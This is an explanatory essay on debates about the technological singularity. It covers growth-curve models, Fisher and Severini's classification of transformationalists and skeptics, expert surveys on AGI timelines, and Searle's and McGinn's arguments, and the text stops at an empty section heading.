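# Weak skeptics, strong skeptics and transformationalists on the technological singularity

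## The singularity idea and three shapes of growth

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot go on as before. Most versions attribute this change to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly machines that surpass people at designing machines. The idea took shape between the 1950s and the early 2000s, and people have argued ever since about whether such a point lies ahead, when it might come, and whether historical data can settle the question. In 2025, Mark Fisher and John Severini divided the participants in this debate into transformationalists and skeptics, with a strong and a weak variant of each. Much of the disagreement is about which mathematical curve best describes the growth of technology.

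### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" comes from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, known only through his friend Ulam (1957), who paraphrased it in the draft of an obituary published the next year. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. His paraphrase is a single sentence, with no date, no mechanism and no mention of thinking machines. In his own essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann wrote about a more concrete limit. He argued that the industrial revolution had used up a safety factor, the geographical and political room into which it had always been able to expand.

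In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would more likely than not build the first such machine within the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

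Good's argument does not depend on any historical trend. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated it as three premises: machines will match human intelligence, machines that match it will lead to machines that exceed it, and those will lead to machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of inclination or deliberate effort prevents it.

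Intelligence can grow in different ways even if every machine is more intelligent than the one before. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows without limit. But if the first gain is 10 percent, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it began, even though every machine is still more intelligent than its maker. The third premise therefore depends on an assumption about how fast the gains shrink, if they shrink at all.

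Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and the earliest printed use listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine. In that piece, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. He wrote that nobody could see into either one, and that the world after the transition would be far beyond human understanding. This bothered him partly as a novelist, because he thought nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without a nuclear war in between to slow progress.

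Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady pace for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030. If it were never to emerge, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. In Vinge's reading, von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

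The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a claim about long-run data. His "law of accelerating returns", as Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set it out, holds that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to build the next, so that its pace rises exponentially. Kurzweil counts both biology and technology as such processes. He put the overall rate of technical progress at a doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (A plain doubling every decade adds up to a little under 15,000. Kurzweil holds in addition that the acceleration is itself growing.)

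Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the machines they have made. The difficulty of foreseeing what follows troubles him less than it does Vinge, because he expects the minds that exist after the Singularity to be a continuation of human civilisation.

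So many people have used the word "singularity" that it has come to mean several things. Chalmers separates a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The loose sense is still in use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, nevertheless found that all careful accounts share three elements: superintelligence, a discontinuity in human history, and acceleration.

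Much of the argument concerns acceleration because it is the part of the singularity idea that historical data can show before the event. But quite different curves can all accelerate. Kurzweil took von Neumann's remark to mean that human progress is exponential, meaning that it repeatedly multiplies by a constant. Ulam's sentence describes progress only as "ever accelerating", and progress can accelerate without being exponential.

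### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so that the doubling time stays the same. If x₀ is the starting value, r the growth rate and t the time elapsed, then

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

and the quantity doubles every ln 2 / r units of time, or about 0.69 / r. What drives it is a stock that adds to itself in proportion to its size, as money does at compound interest. Kurzweil derives exponential growth in computing from a feedback of this kind. He assumes that the power of computers is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to the power of the computers. Put the two together and knowledge grows in proportion to itself.

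Exponential growth is easy to misjudge by eye because the curve seems to bend sharply at one point, but the position of that bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Any stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of any other stretch of the same length, and on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve is a straight line. It therefore has no point matching the "knee of the curve" that Kurzweil described in 2005, when he wrote that technology was reaching the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive.

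His parable of the lily pads is a better example. The pads on a lake double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water, and after seven more doublings (a factor of 128) they have covered the lake and killed the fish. This shows very well how late exponential growth becomes noticeable. It also shows that such growth can reach a limit, though he did not use it to make that point, since the pads stop doubling once they cover the lake.

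Logistic growth, whose graph is the S-curve, builds the shore into the formula. With a ceiling K,

x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀) / x₀) · e^(−rt))

Logistic growth comes from the same self-multiplication as exponential growth, but its percentage rate falls as a limited resource runs out, such as food for a population of rabbits or buyers who do not yet own a product. The rate at any moment is r · (1 − x/K), where r is the initial rate, x is the current size and K is the ceiling, so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used. Far below the ceiling, the curve looks exponential. At half the ceiling it reaches its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down.

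Hyperbolic growth goes the other way. Its doubling times keep shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date T:

x(t) = C / (T − t)

Here C is a constant that sets the scale. The value doubles each time the remaining time, T − t, halves. A quantity that starts at 1 with 100 years remaining reaches 2 when 50 years remain, 4 when 25 remain and 8 when 12.5 remain, with infinitely many doublings within the 100 years. Feedback drives this growth, because a quantity twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

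In 1996 the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the formula gives infinite speed. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere, though perhaps far above human capacity.

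Hyperbolic growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil explained the word in 2005 with a hyperbolic function, y = 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches zero. His own law, however, is exponential, or in the case of computing "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate also grows exponentially. He gets the double exponential by adding exponentially rising spending on computers to his model. Even a double exponential has a finite value on every date, and Kurzweil says that growth rates will remain finite and will only look infinite to people with unenhanced minds. His date of 2045 is thus a judgement about when change becomes overwhelming, rather than a point at which an equation breaks down.

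Kurzweil assumes that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. He calls this conservative because, he argues, independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If power rose with the square of knowledge instead, and everything else in his simpler model stayed the same, knowledge would grow hyperbolically and reach infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The long-run forecast therefore depends heavily on an exponent that nobody can derive from first principles.

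### Two curves with the same beginning

A made-up example shows how much can be learned from past growth about which curve a quantity is following. An exponential curve starts at 1 and doubles every decade, growing about 7.2 percent a year. A logistic curve has the same start, nearly the same early growth and a ceiling of 100. A second logistic curve is the same as the first except that its ceiling is 1,000.

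| Years elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.99 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 60 | 64 | 39 | 60 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

After 30 years the exponential curve reaches 8 and the lower logistic curve about 7.5. Few historical series are accurate enough to reveal this gap of between 6 and 7 percent, and those that go back centuries are the least likely to be. After 60 years the curves reach 64 and about 39, and after 100 years they reach 1,024 and about 91, which differ by a factor of eleven.

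The lower curve doesn't reach its inflection point until year 66, so someone watching it in year 60 sees each decade add more than the last and could truthfully report that growth is still accelerating. The percentage growth rate shows the slowdown earlier. By year 60 it has fallen 39 percent from its original value, which should be visible even in rough data. In year 30 it has fallen only about 7 percent, which an ordinary run of good or bad years could hide.

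Hyperbolic growth can mislead in the opposite direction. It is the only one of the three with a singularity, yet it grows the least over the first 60 years. The quantity that starts at 1 and approaches infinity in year 100 has reached only 1.4 after 30 years and 2.5 after 60, when the exponential is at 64. It stays below the exponential until about five weeks before year 100.

More data would help mainly if it came from the years being forecast. At year 30 the ceilings of 100 and 1,000 give values of 7.5 and 7.9, so even a forecaster who is sure that a ceiling exists cannot say where it is. Choosing one curve over another therefore requires something besides the fit, usually a theory of what drives the growth and what might stop it. Kurzweil has such a theory. He grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he holds that new technologies take over as old ones level off, and he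 puts the limits of matter and energy more than a century away. A critic who thinks the limits are nearer can fit a different curve to the same data.

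## How the four positions are defined

In *Making AI Inevitable*, an article in the collection *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine why some well-informed people expect advanced AI to transform society while others do not. They set aside whether it would help or harm people. They trace the disagreement mostly to beliefs about history and technological change, and much less to technical knowledge of AI. Their classification separates critics with different objections. A critic who fits an S-curve where Kurzweil fits an exponential still thinks that people can learn about the distant future of technology from its past. Other critics think nobody can, and a few think that the advanced AI in question could never exist.

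### Two camps and their variants

Transformationalists hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, usually because they think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is on the way, loosely meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. Skeptics doubt that AI can or will live up to these expectations. Fisher and Severini divide each camp by how much epistemic risk, the risk of believing something false, its members tolerate. Someone with a high tolerance is willing to draw a large conclusion from little evidence.

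| Position | What its holders think | Whom Fisher and Severini place there |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | The transformation is inevitable | Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman, Suleyman |
| Weak transformationalist | The transformation is probable, but the conditions for it may fail | Bostrom |
| Weak skeptic | Long-term forecasting is worth attempting, but transformationalists use the wrong growth rate or model | Modis, Snooks |
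| Strong skeptic | Nobody can meaningfully make such forecasts, or they deserve little priority, or non-biological intelligence is impossible | Searle, McGinn, Boden, Acemoglu |

Fisher and Severini place Vinge in the top row because in 1983 he was more certain that the singularity would come than how it would come, and he dismissed the process as unimportant. They place Kurzweil there because he extends his law of accelerating returns back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and calls the Singularity "our destiny". Altman wrote in 2021 of a "Moore's Law for everything", a reference to the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and called the resulting future "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later headed Microsoft's AI division, distances himself from the singularity movement in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023).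 Fisher and Severini think he still keeps its argument, but replaces Kurzweil's cosmic purpose with an autonomous logic of "technology".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used to head Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is their example of the weak variant. In 2009 he said the transformation would happen only if current trends in technology continued and superintelligence turned out to be feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain.

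Among the skeptics, the forecaster Theodore Modis argues that whatever grows under competition eventually reaches a limit, and the systems theorist Graeme Snooks rejects Kurzweil's models as unscientific but offers a model of his own. Both work with long-run history. The philosopher John Searle argues that machines cannot have minds, and the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that people cannot understand consciousness well enough to build it. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, thinks the obstacles to AGI are numerous and doubts the value of long-term prediction altogether. The economist Daron Acemoglu is counted among them because he deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

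### The three dividing questions

Fisher and Severini trace these differences to three questions that they argue no scientific proof can settle. The most basic is whether people could build a non-biological intelligence and know that they had done so. A firm "no" ends the debate about AGI and leaves only the enhancement of biological minds. Bostrom thinks that route could also lead to superintelligence, though a brain would still be limited by its neurons, which are tens of millions of times slower than transistors. Fisher and Severini doubt that performance figures alone will be enough to recognise a machine intelligence, because computers have long been better than people at calculation and it is still unsettled whether they understand anything.

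People also disagree about the right time frame for a technological prediction. Kurzweil begins with the origin of the universe, whereas most social scientists study decades or centuries. Fisher and Severini partly blame the poor state of long-range argument on academics, who left it to outsiders with their own methods and vocabulary.

This question matters more now that some forecasts fall within ten years. In 1993, Vinge wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Someone who refused to look more than ten years ahead could ignore that forecast, because the ten years would have ended in 2003. Acemoglu published his ten-year estimate in 2024, so a forecast of AGI by the early 2030s falls within the period he covers, and he can hardly dismiss it as too distant.

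Fisher and Severini argue that the course of progress depends on how fast innovations grow relative to bottlenecks. Innovations add to technology roughly in proportion to what already exists, while bottlenecks are problems that hold up progress until somebody solves them. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, technology is in a steady state. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next one easier and the world heads for a singularity. Kurzweil expects a singularity, while Acemoglu's view fits the steady state. Fisher and Severini add that history may alternate between the three.

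This model makes fewer distinctions than the mathematics allows. A stock that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially, and economists call growth at a constant percentage rate "steady-state growth". Yet Fisher and Severini contrast exponential growth with the steady state. They also have no separate category for hyperbolic growth, so two people who disagree about whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic could give the same answer to their question.

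They use the three questions to derive what they call the high argumentative burden of the transformationalist. A transformationalist must hold that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will go on growing exponentially. The strong variant requires certainty about all of this, whereas a skeptic needs to reject only one part. The burden also applies to less certain forecasters, because someone who gives each of three independent claims an 80 percent chance should give the combination only about 51 percent.

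But a transformationalist does not need all three. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, for instance, uses no historical trend. If Good is right, growth could be slow and irregular until the first ultraintelligent machine is built and still end in a transformation. The burden falls mainly on people who argue as Kurzweil does.

### What weak skeptics accept

Modis and Kurzweil draw on much the same history. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis's early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book. A weak skeptic who "accepts the data" accepts the dates and quantities, and also agrees to combine them into a single series and to reason about the future from its shape.

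Many historians would object to compressing the history of life and technology into one series, because whoever does so has to choose which events count and leave out the circumstances that explain them. Fisher and Severini observe that weak skeptics need not deny this, and may well grant that quantifying history on such a scale is epistemically suspect. Weak skeptics accept these drawbacks because they want general patterns, but they dispute the transformationalist's conclusion. A strong skeptic may also accept the individual dates, but does not think general patterns justify the drawbacks. The weak attitude has spread with "big history", a field that places human history within patterns going back to the beginning of the universe.

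Weak skeptics who take this line, such as Modis, draw an S-curve through a series of chosen events, so they cannot easily object that Kurzweil's series of chosen events proves nothing. Fisher and Severini argue against Modis that treating the S-curve as the natural form of growth forces many different processes into one class, and that this needs as much defence as Kurzweil's exponential.

The weak skeptic's criticism of Kurzweil is stronger than his own forecast of a slowdown, because only the forecast depends on such series being a sound basis for prediction. He can argue that even if they are, the exponential is the wrong curve for them.

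### Difficult cases

The word "strong" means different things in the two camps. A strong transformationalist is certain about the future, while a strong skeptic typically refuses to forecast it. If the four positions were ranked only by tolerance for epistemic risk, the strong transformationalist would be at one end and the strong skeptic at the other, with the two weak positions next to each other in the middle.

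Even on this reading, Searle is an awkward case. As Fisher and Severini present him, he holds that non-biological intelligence is impossible, which is a confident claim about all future technology rather than a cautious one. Boden and Acemoglu, by contrast, decline to look far ahead. These are different reasons for skepticism, and evidence that bears on one may not bear on the other.

Fisher and Severini call Modis a weak skeptic because his method is to forecast from long-run data. The label doesn't reflect how sure he is, since he titled a 2012 chapter "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". A transformationalist who wrote with equal assurance that the singularity must happen would count as strong.

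Vinge's place among the strong transformationalists is also open to question. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that developments once thought to be a million years away "will likely happen in the next century", and he described what the world would look like if superhuman intelligence never arrived. His position sounds closer to Bostrom's view than to Kurzweil's talk of destiny. In their abstract, Fisher and Severini attribute a belief in inevitability to transformationalists as a group, but in the body of the article they attribute it only to the strong ones.

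Weak transformationalists and weak skeptics are the hardest to tell apart, because both make forecasts and neither claims certainty. Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, has said that he and Modis, a weak skeptic, disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. If he is right, even strong transformationalists differ from weak skeptics only in degree.

An expert's position also depends on what counts as a transformation. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts estimated how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the statistician Nate Silver's scale. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance to an impact comparable to electricity, 24 percent to one comparable to agriculture, and 11 percent to one comparable to the rise of humans. If a transformation means an impact at least comparable to electricity,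 the average expert gives it a 70 percent chance and is a weak transformationalist. If it means an impact at least comparable to agriculture, the chance is 35 percent, and the same expert looks like a weak skeptic. Fisher and Severini do not say where the threshold lies.

### The surveys behind Bostrom's forecast

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is Fisher and Severini's main example of a weak position that contains strong assumptions. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and used surveys of experts instead. He concluded from them that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century, if not considerably sooner, and that superintelligence might follow soon after. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts had taken their dates from the singularity movement, whose ideas were then widespread among AI researchers. If so, a survey would obscure where the forecast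 came from and make it look more scientific than it was.

Bostrom ran the most recent of his surveys himself, in 2012 and 2013. He and Müller asked four groups when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years after that.

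| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
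| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. They also note that people who answer such a survey probably already think AGI is worth discussing. The conference audiences differed in outlook, however. The AGI researchers were committed to building general intelligence, but Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophers and theorists as often critical of claims that progress would be easy.

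The table shows roughly how much the selection mattered. The other three groups put the 50 percent date between 2048 and 2050, so including the AGI researchers, who gave 72 of the 170 replies, made the overall date about a decade earlier. "By mid-century" still holds without them, but only just. The estimate for the step to superintelligence depends on them much more. They gave that step a 90 percent chance of happening within 30 years, whereas the most-cited authors gave it 50 percent. The objection is therefore strongest against the second part of Bostrom's conclusion.

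Müller and Bostrom knew about the problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, told them he would not think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". They then picked 28 people at random who had not replied and pressed them to answer. Three did, too few to show much, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected a later date. Separately, 28 respondents said the chance would never reach 90 percent. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, so their 90 percent date of 2075 is probably too early as a summary of the whole sample. They wrote that they had wanted to gauge perceptions, not obtain well-founded predictions.

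An earlier poll, taken at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research and reprinted by Müller and Bostrom, gave very different results. The 123 participants were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another fifty said never. The 2006 question set a higher bar than the later one, since a machine could do most jobs well without simulating every aspect of human intelligence. The audiences were also different, and nobody can tell from the totals how much each difference contributed.

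### Newer surveys and the selection problem

Later surveys have dealt with part of the objection. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. They invited people who had published at leading AI venues, whether or not those people had attended a conference run by the organisers. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier.

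Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, so self-selection remained possible. Grace and colleagues looked for participation bias by comparing how different groups responded, but they could use only what they knew about people who did not answer, which did not include their opinion of AGI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by citing a survey of AI researchers that was 53 percent larger but had a response rate of only 4 percent.

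The wording of the questions affected the forecasts far more than any visible effect of who was surveyed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, stress that the same survey produced a median of 2116 when it asked about the full automation of labour, 69 years later than its median for outperforming humans at every task. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between doing tasks and replacing workers, but it is hard to believe that all of it does. By comparison, the AGI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey moved the median by about ten years.

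The newest large source is a standing panel that began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and that participants wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. The panel also includes "superforecasters", whom the organisers chose mostly for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They are a useful check on the experts because they were not chosen for working on AI.

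In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

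The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Given the 80 percent chance that it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, and it doesn't reach 50 percent until around 2057. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine medians from different people. The forecast is also partly circular, because panelists are predicting what a majority of panelists will one day say.

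The agreement between experts and superforecasters is some evidence against a strong selection effect. So is the experts' excess caution in at least one forecast, since a panel full of believers in an imminent singularity should have predicted faster progress than occurred. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, and underestimating a test score doesn't mean the experts were wrong about the date of AGI.

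A forecasting survey's results can depend on who chooses to take part. In an annual exercise that anyone may join, the median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is about two decades earlier than the panel's date. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found no significant difference in short-term accuracy between people who expected such machines by 2030 and people who expected them later.

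The selection objection is thus much weaker against the dates, though it still has some force because response rates are low. The other part of the charge, that experts absorbed their expectations from the singularity movement, is harder to test, because surveying more experts or better-chosen ones would not show where their beliefs came from. Fisher and Severini call such an influence likely but do not trace it in individual answers. A survey's median will also leave out the view of strong skeptics who think the question is senseless, since they will do as Dreyfus did.

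### Inevitability and competition

Fisher and Severini believe that belief in the strong position can help make it true. Vinge had already argued in 1993 that people would do anything to build superhuman machines first because they stood to gain so much. In Fisher and Severini's argument, a company or government that thinks AGI is certain to come will conclude that its only choice is whether to lead or follow. It therefore spends heavily, its rivals respond by spending more, and the spending brings AGI closer. Fisher and Severini propose adding this "competition explosion" to the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers distinguishes.

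The industry's investment gives this some support. Large technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which some people read as a well-informed bet that transformative AI is near. Sarma and colleagues warn that the same companies make many of the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts are not independent evidence. A company might also spend because it fears falling behind, even if it is not convinced that transformative AI is achievable. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable*, a technology ethicist adds that AI companies profit when people regard AI as inevitable, and that in military affairs talk of inevitability favours arms races over arms control.

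Belief can hasten only what is possible. If Searle is right, no amount of competition will produce a machine that understands. If AGI arrives because enough powerful people believed in it, it will have depended on their choices and so was not inevitable in Kurzweil's sense. Fisher and Severini argue that people who appreciate how hard such forecasts are will see more room for governments and companies to influence how the technology develops.

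### Other ways to sort the debate

Older classifications sort claims by their content, regardless of how confidently people hold them. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas. Accelerating Change is the idea that technological progress speeds up further progress. Its strong form holds that this progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The Event Horizon is the idea that minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange or, in the strong form, wholly unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion is Good's feedback loop, which in its strong form runs at the speed of electronics until it reaches physical limits.

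Yudkowsky thought that the modest forms support one another and that the strong forms tend to conflict. Extending today's hardware trend to 2099 contradicts the strong Event Horizon, because the forecast covers a period in which smarter minds are making the decisions. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion, in which progress would outpace the old trend. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate of Accelerating Change and Vinge as the advocate of the Event Horizon. Fisher and Severini put both men in one category, which hides this conflict.

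Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) counts nine meanings of the term, from accelerating change to infinite progress in finite time. One is the inflection point of an S-curve, and Sandberg lists Modis among its proponents. Modis is therefore the leading critic of the singularity in one classification and a proponent of a singularity in another. The two positions are compatible, because a civilisation at the midpoint of an S-curve would be living through the fastest change in its history. Yudkowsky dismissed this meaning as a definition without an argument.

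Some people fall between the camps for other reasons. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose view Eden describes, agrees with the transformationalists about acceleration and the coming of superintelligence, but agrees with the skeptics that superintelligence would not be a break in history. He sees it as one more step in a long series of increasingly complex systems, no more important than earlier ones.

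More recently, Sarma and colleagues distinguished three archetypes in a similar disagreement on the scale of decades. Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of current AI systems, together with AI-assisted research, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm-shift advocates think today's methods are a sound foundation but need significant additions. Economic skeptics may accept an early date for AGI but expect regulation, slow-moving organisations and physical production to delay its effects on the economy until the 2040s or later.

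Fisher and Severini have no clear place for an economic skeptic who expects AGI in 2030 but little change to everyday life until 2045. They treat the arrival of AGI and the transformation of society as almost a single question, though electricity took between two and four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Their scheme is also inexact about the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Sarma and colleagues count as a paradigm-shift advocate. LeCun argues that language models of the current kind cannot reach human-level intelligence, and in 2024 he said that getting there would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. He is a skeptic in debates about language models, but by Fisher and Severini's definitions he would probably be a weak transformationalist.

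The three archetypes cover people who disagree about how AGI will arrive and how fast it will spread. Searle, who denies that AGI is possible, fits none of them. Neither does Boden, who doubts that such long-range predictions are worth making.

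## Why strong skeptics reject the question

Strong skeptics reject the question of whether technology will follow an exponential or an S-curve. Some hold that people cannot build an intelligent machine, so neither curve would lead to one. Others hold that nobody can forecast the long-term course of technology, including which curve it will follow. But the best-known arguments that intelligent machines are impossible concern whether machines can understand or be conscious, and they put no limit on what machines can do.

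### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a person asked about it will say no. Roger Schank's programs at Yale could give the same kind of answer. Some researchers held that a computer running the right program literally understands the story. Searle called this view "strong AI" and devised a thought experiment against it.

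Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first by their shapes alone. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

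Searle has everything a computer would have from running the program, but he does not understand the stories. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

The most common objection is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand nothing. This answer persuades only people who think that a man must understand whatever a system inside him understands. Searle replies that the only reason to believe in a second, Chinese-speaking system is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

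Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, or having it simulate every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle adapts the story to both. In the first version, some of the symbols come from a camera and others drive motors, without the man knowing it. In the second, the man imitates the neurons by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle thinks such a simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

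Searle's conclusion is narrower than his reputation suggests. He says that a machine could obviously think, because people are such machines, and that an artificial nervous system enough like a human one could think too. Whether some other chemistry would work is, he writes, "an empirical question", like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. In a 1990 Scientific American article, he again separates whether a machine can think from whether running a program is enough for thinking.

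Fisher and Severini are therefore wrong to say Searle believes that intelligence can arise only from biological evolution. They also liken his criticism to Acemoglu's concern that AI systems trained on human behaviour will not outperform people, but that concern is about performance, and Searle allows the man in the Chinese room to perform perfectly.

If Searle is right, his argument mainly undermines the hope that people will one day live on as computer programs. An uploaded person might talk exactly as before but have no mind. Even without a mind, the same computer could still design a better chip.

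### McGinn and the limits of human understanding

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain produces consciousness, but that human minds cannot grasp it. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property when it cannot form a concept of that property, as a monkey cannot form the concept of an electron. People can study experience by introspection and the brain with their senses and instruments, but neither method reveals both. McGinn thinks people could not infer the property that links the brain to experience from either source, so they could never solve the mind-body problem even though it has a natural solution.

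If this argument is sound, nobody will ever have a full theory of consciousness, so nobody could use one to check whether a machine is conscious. People might still be able to build a conscious machine, because they can make things they don't understand. An unconscious machine might also perform well. Fisher and Severini say that McGinn doubts whether people can understand consciousness, which is more accurate than their grouping him with Searle as someone who thinks non-biological intelligence is impossible.

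### The frame problem

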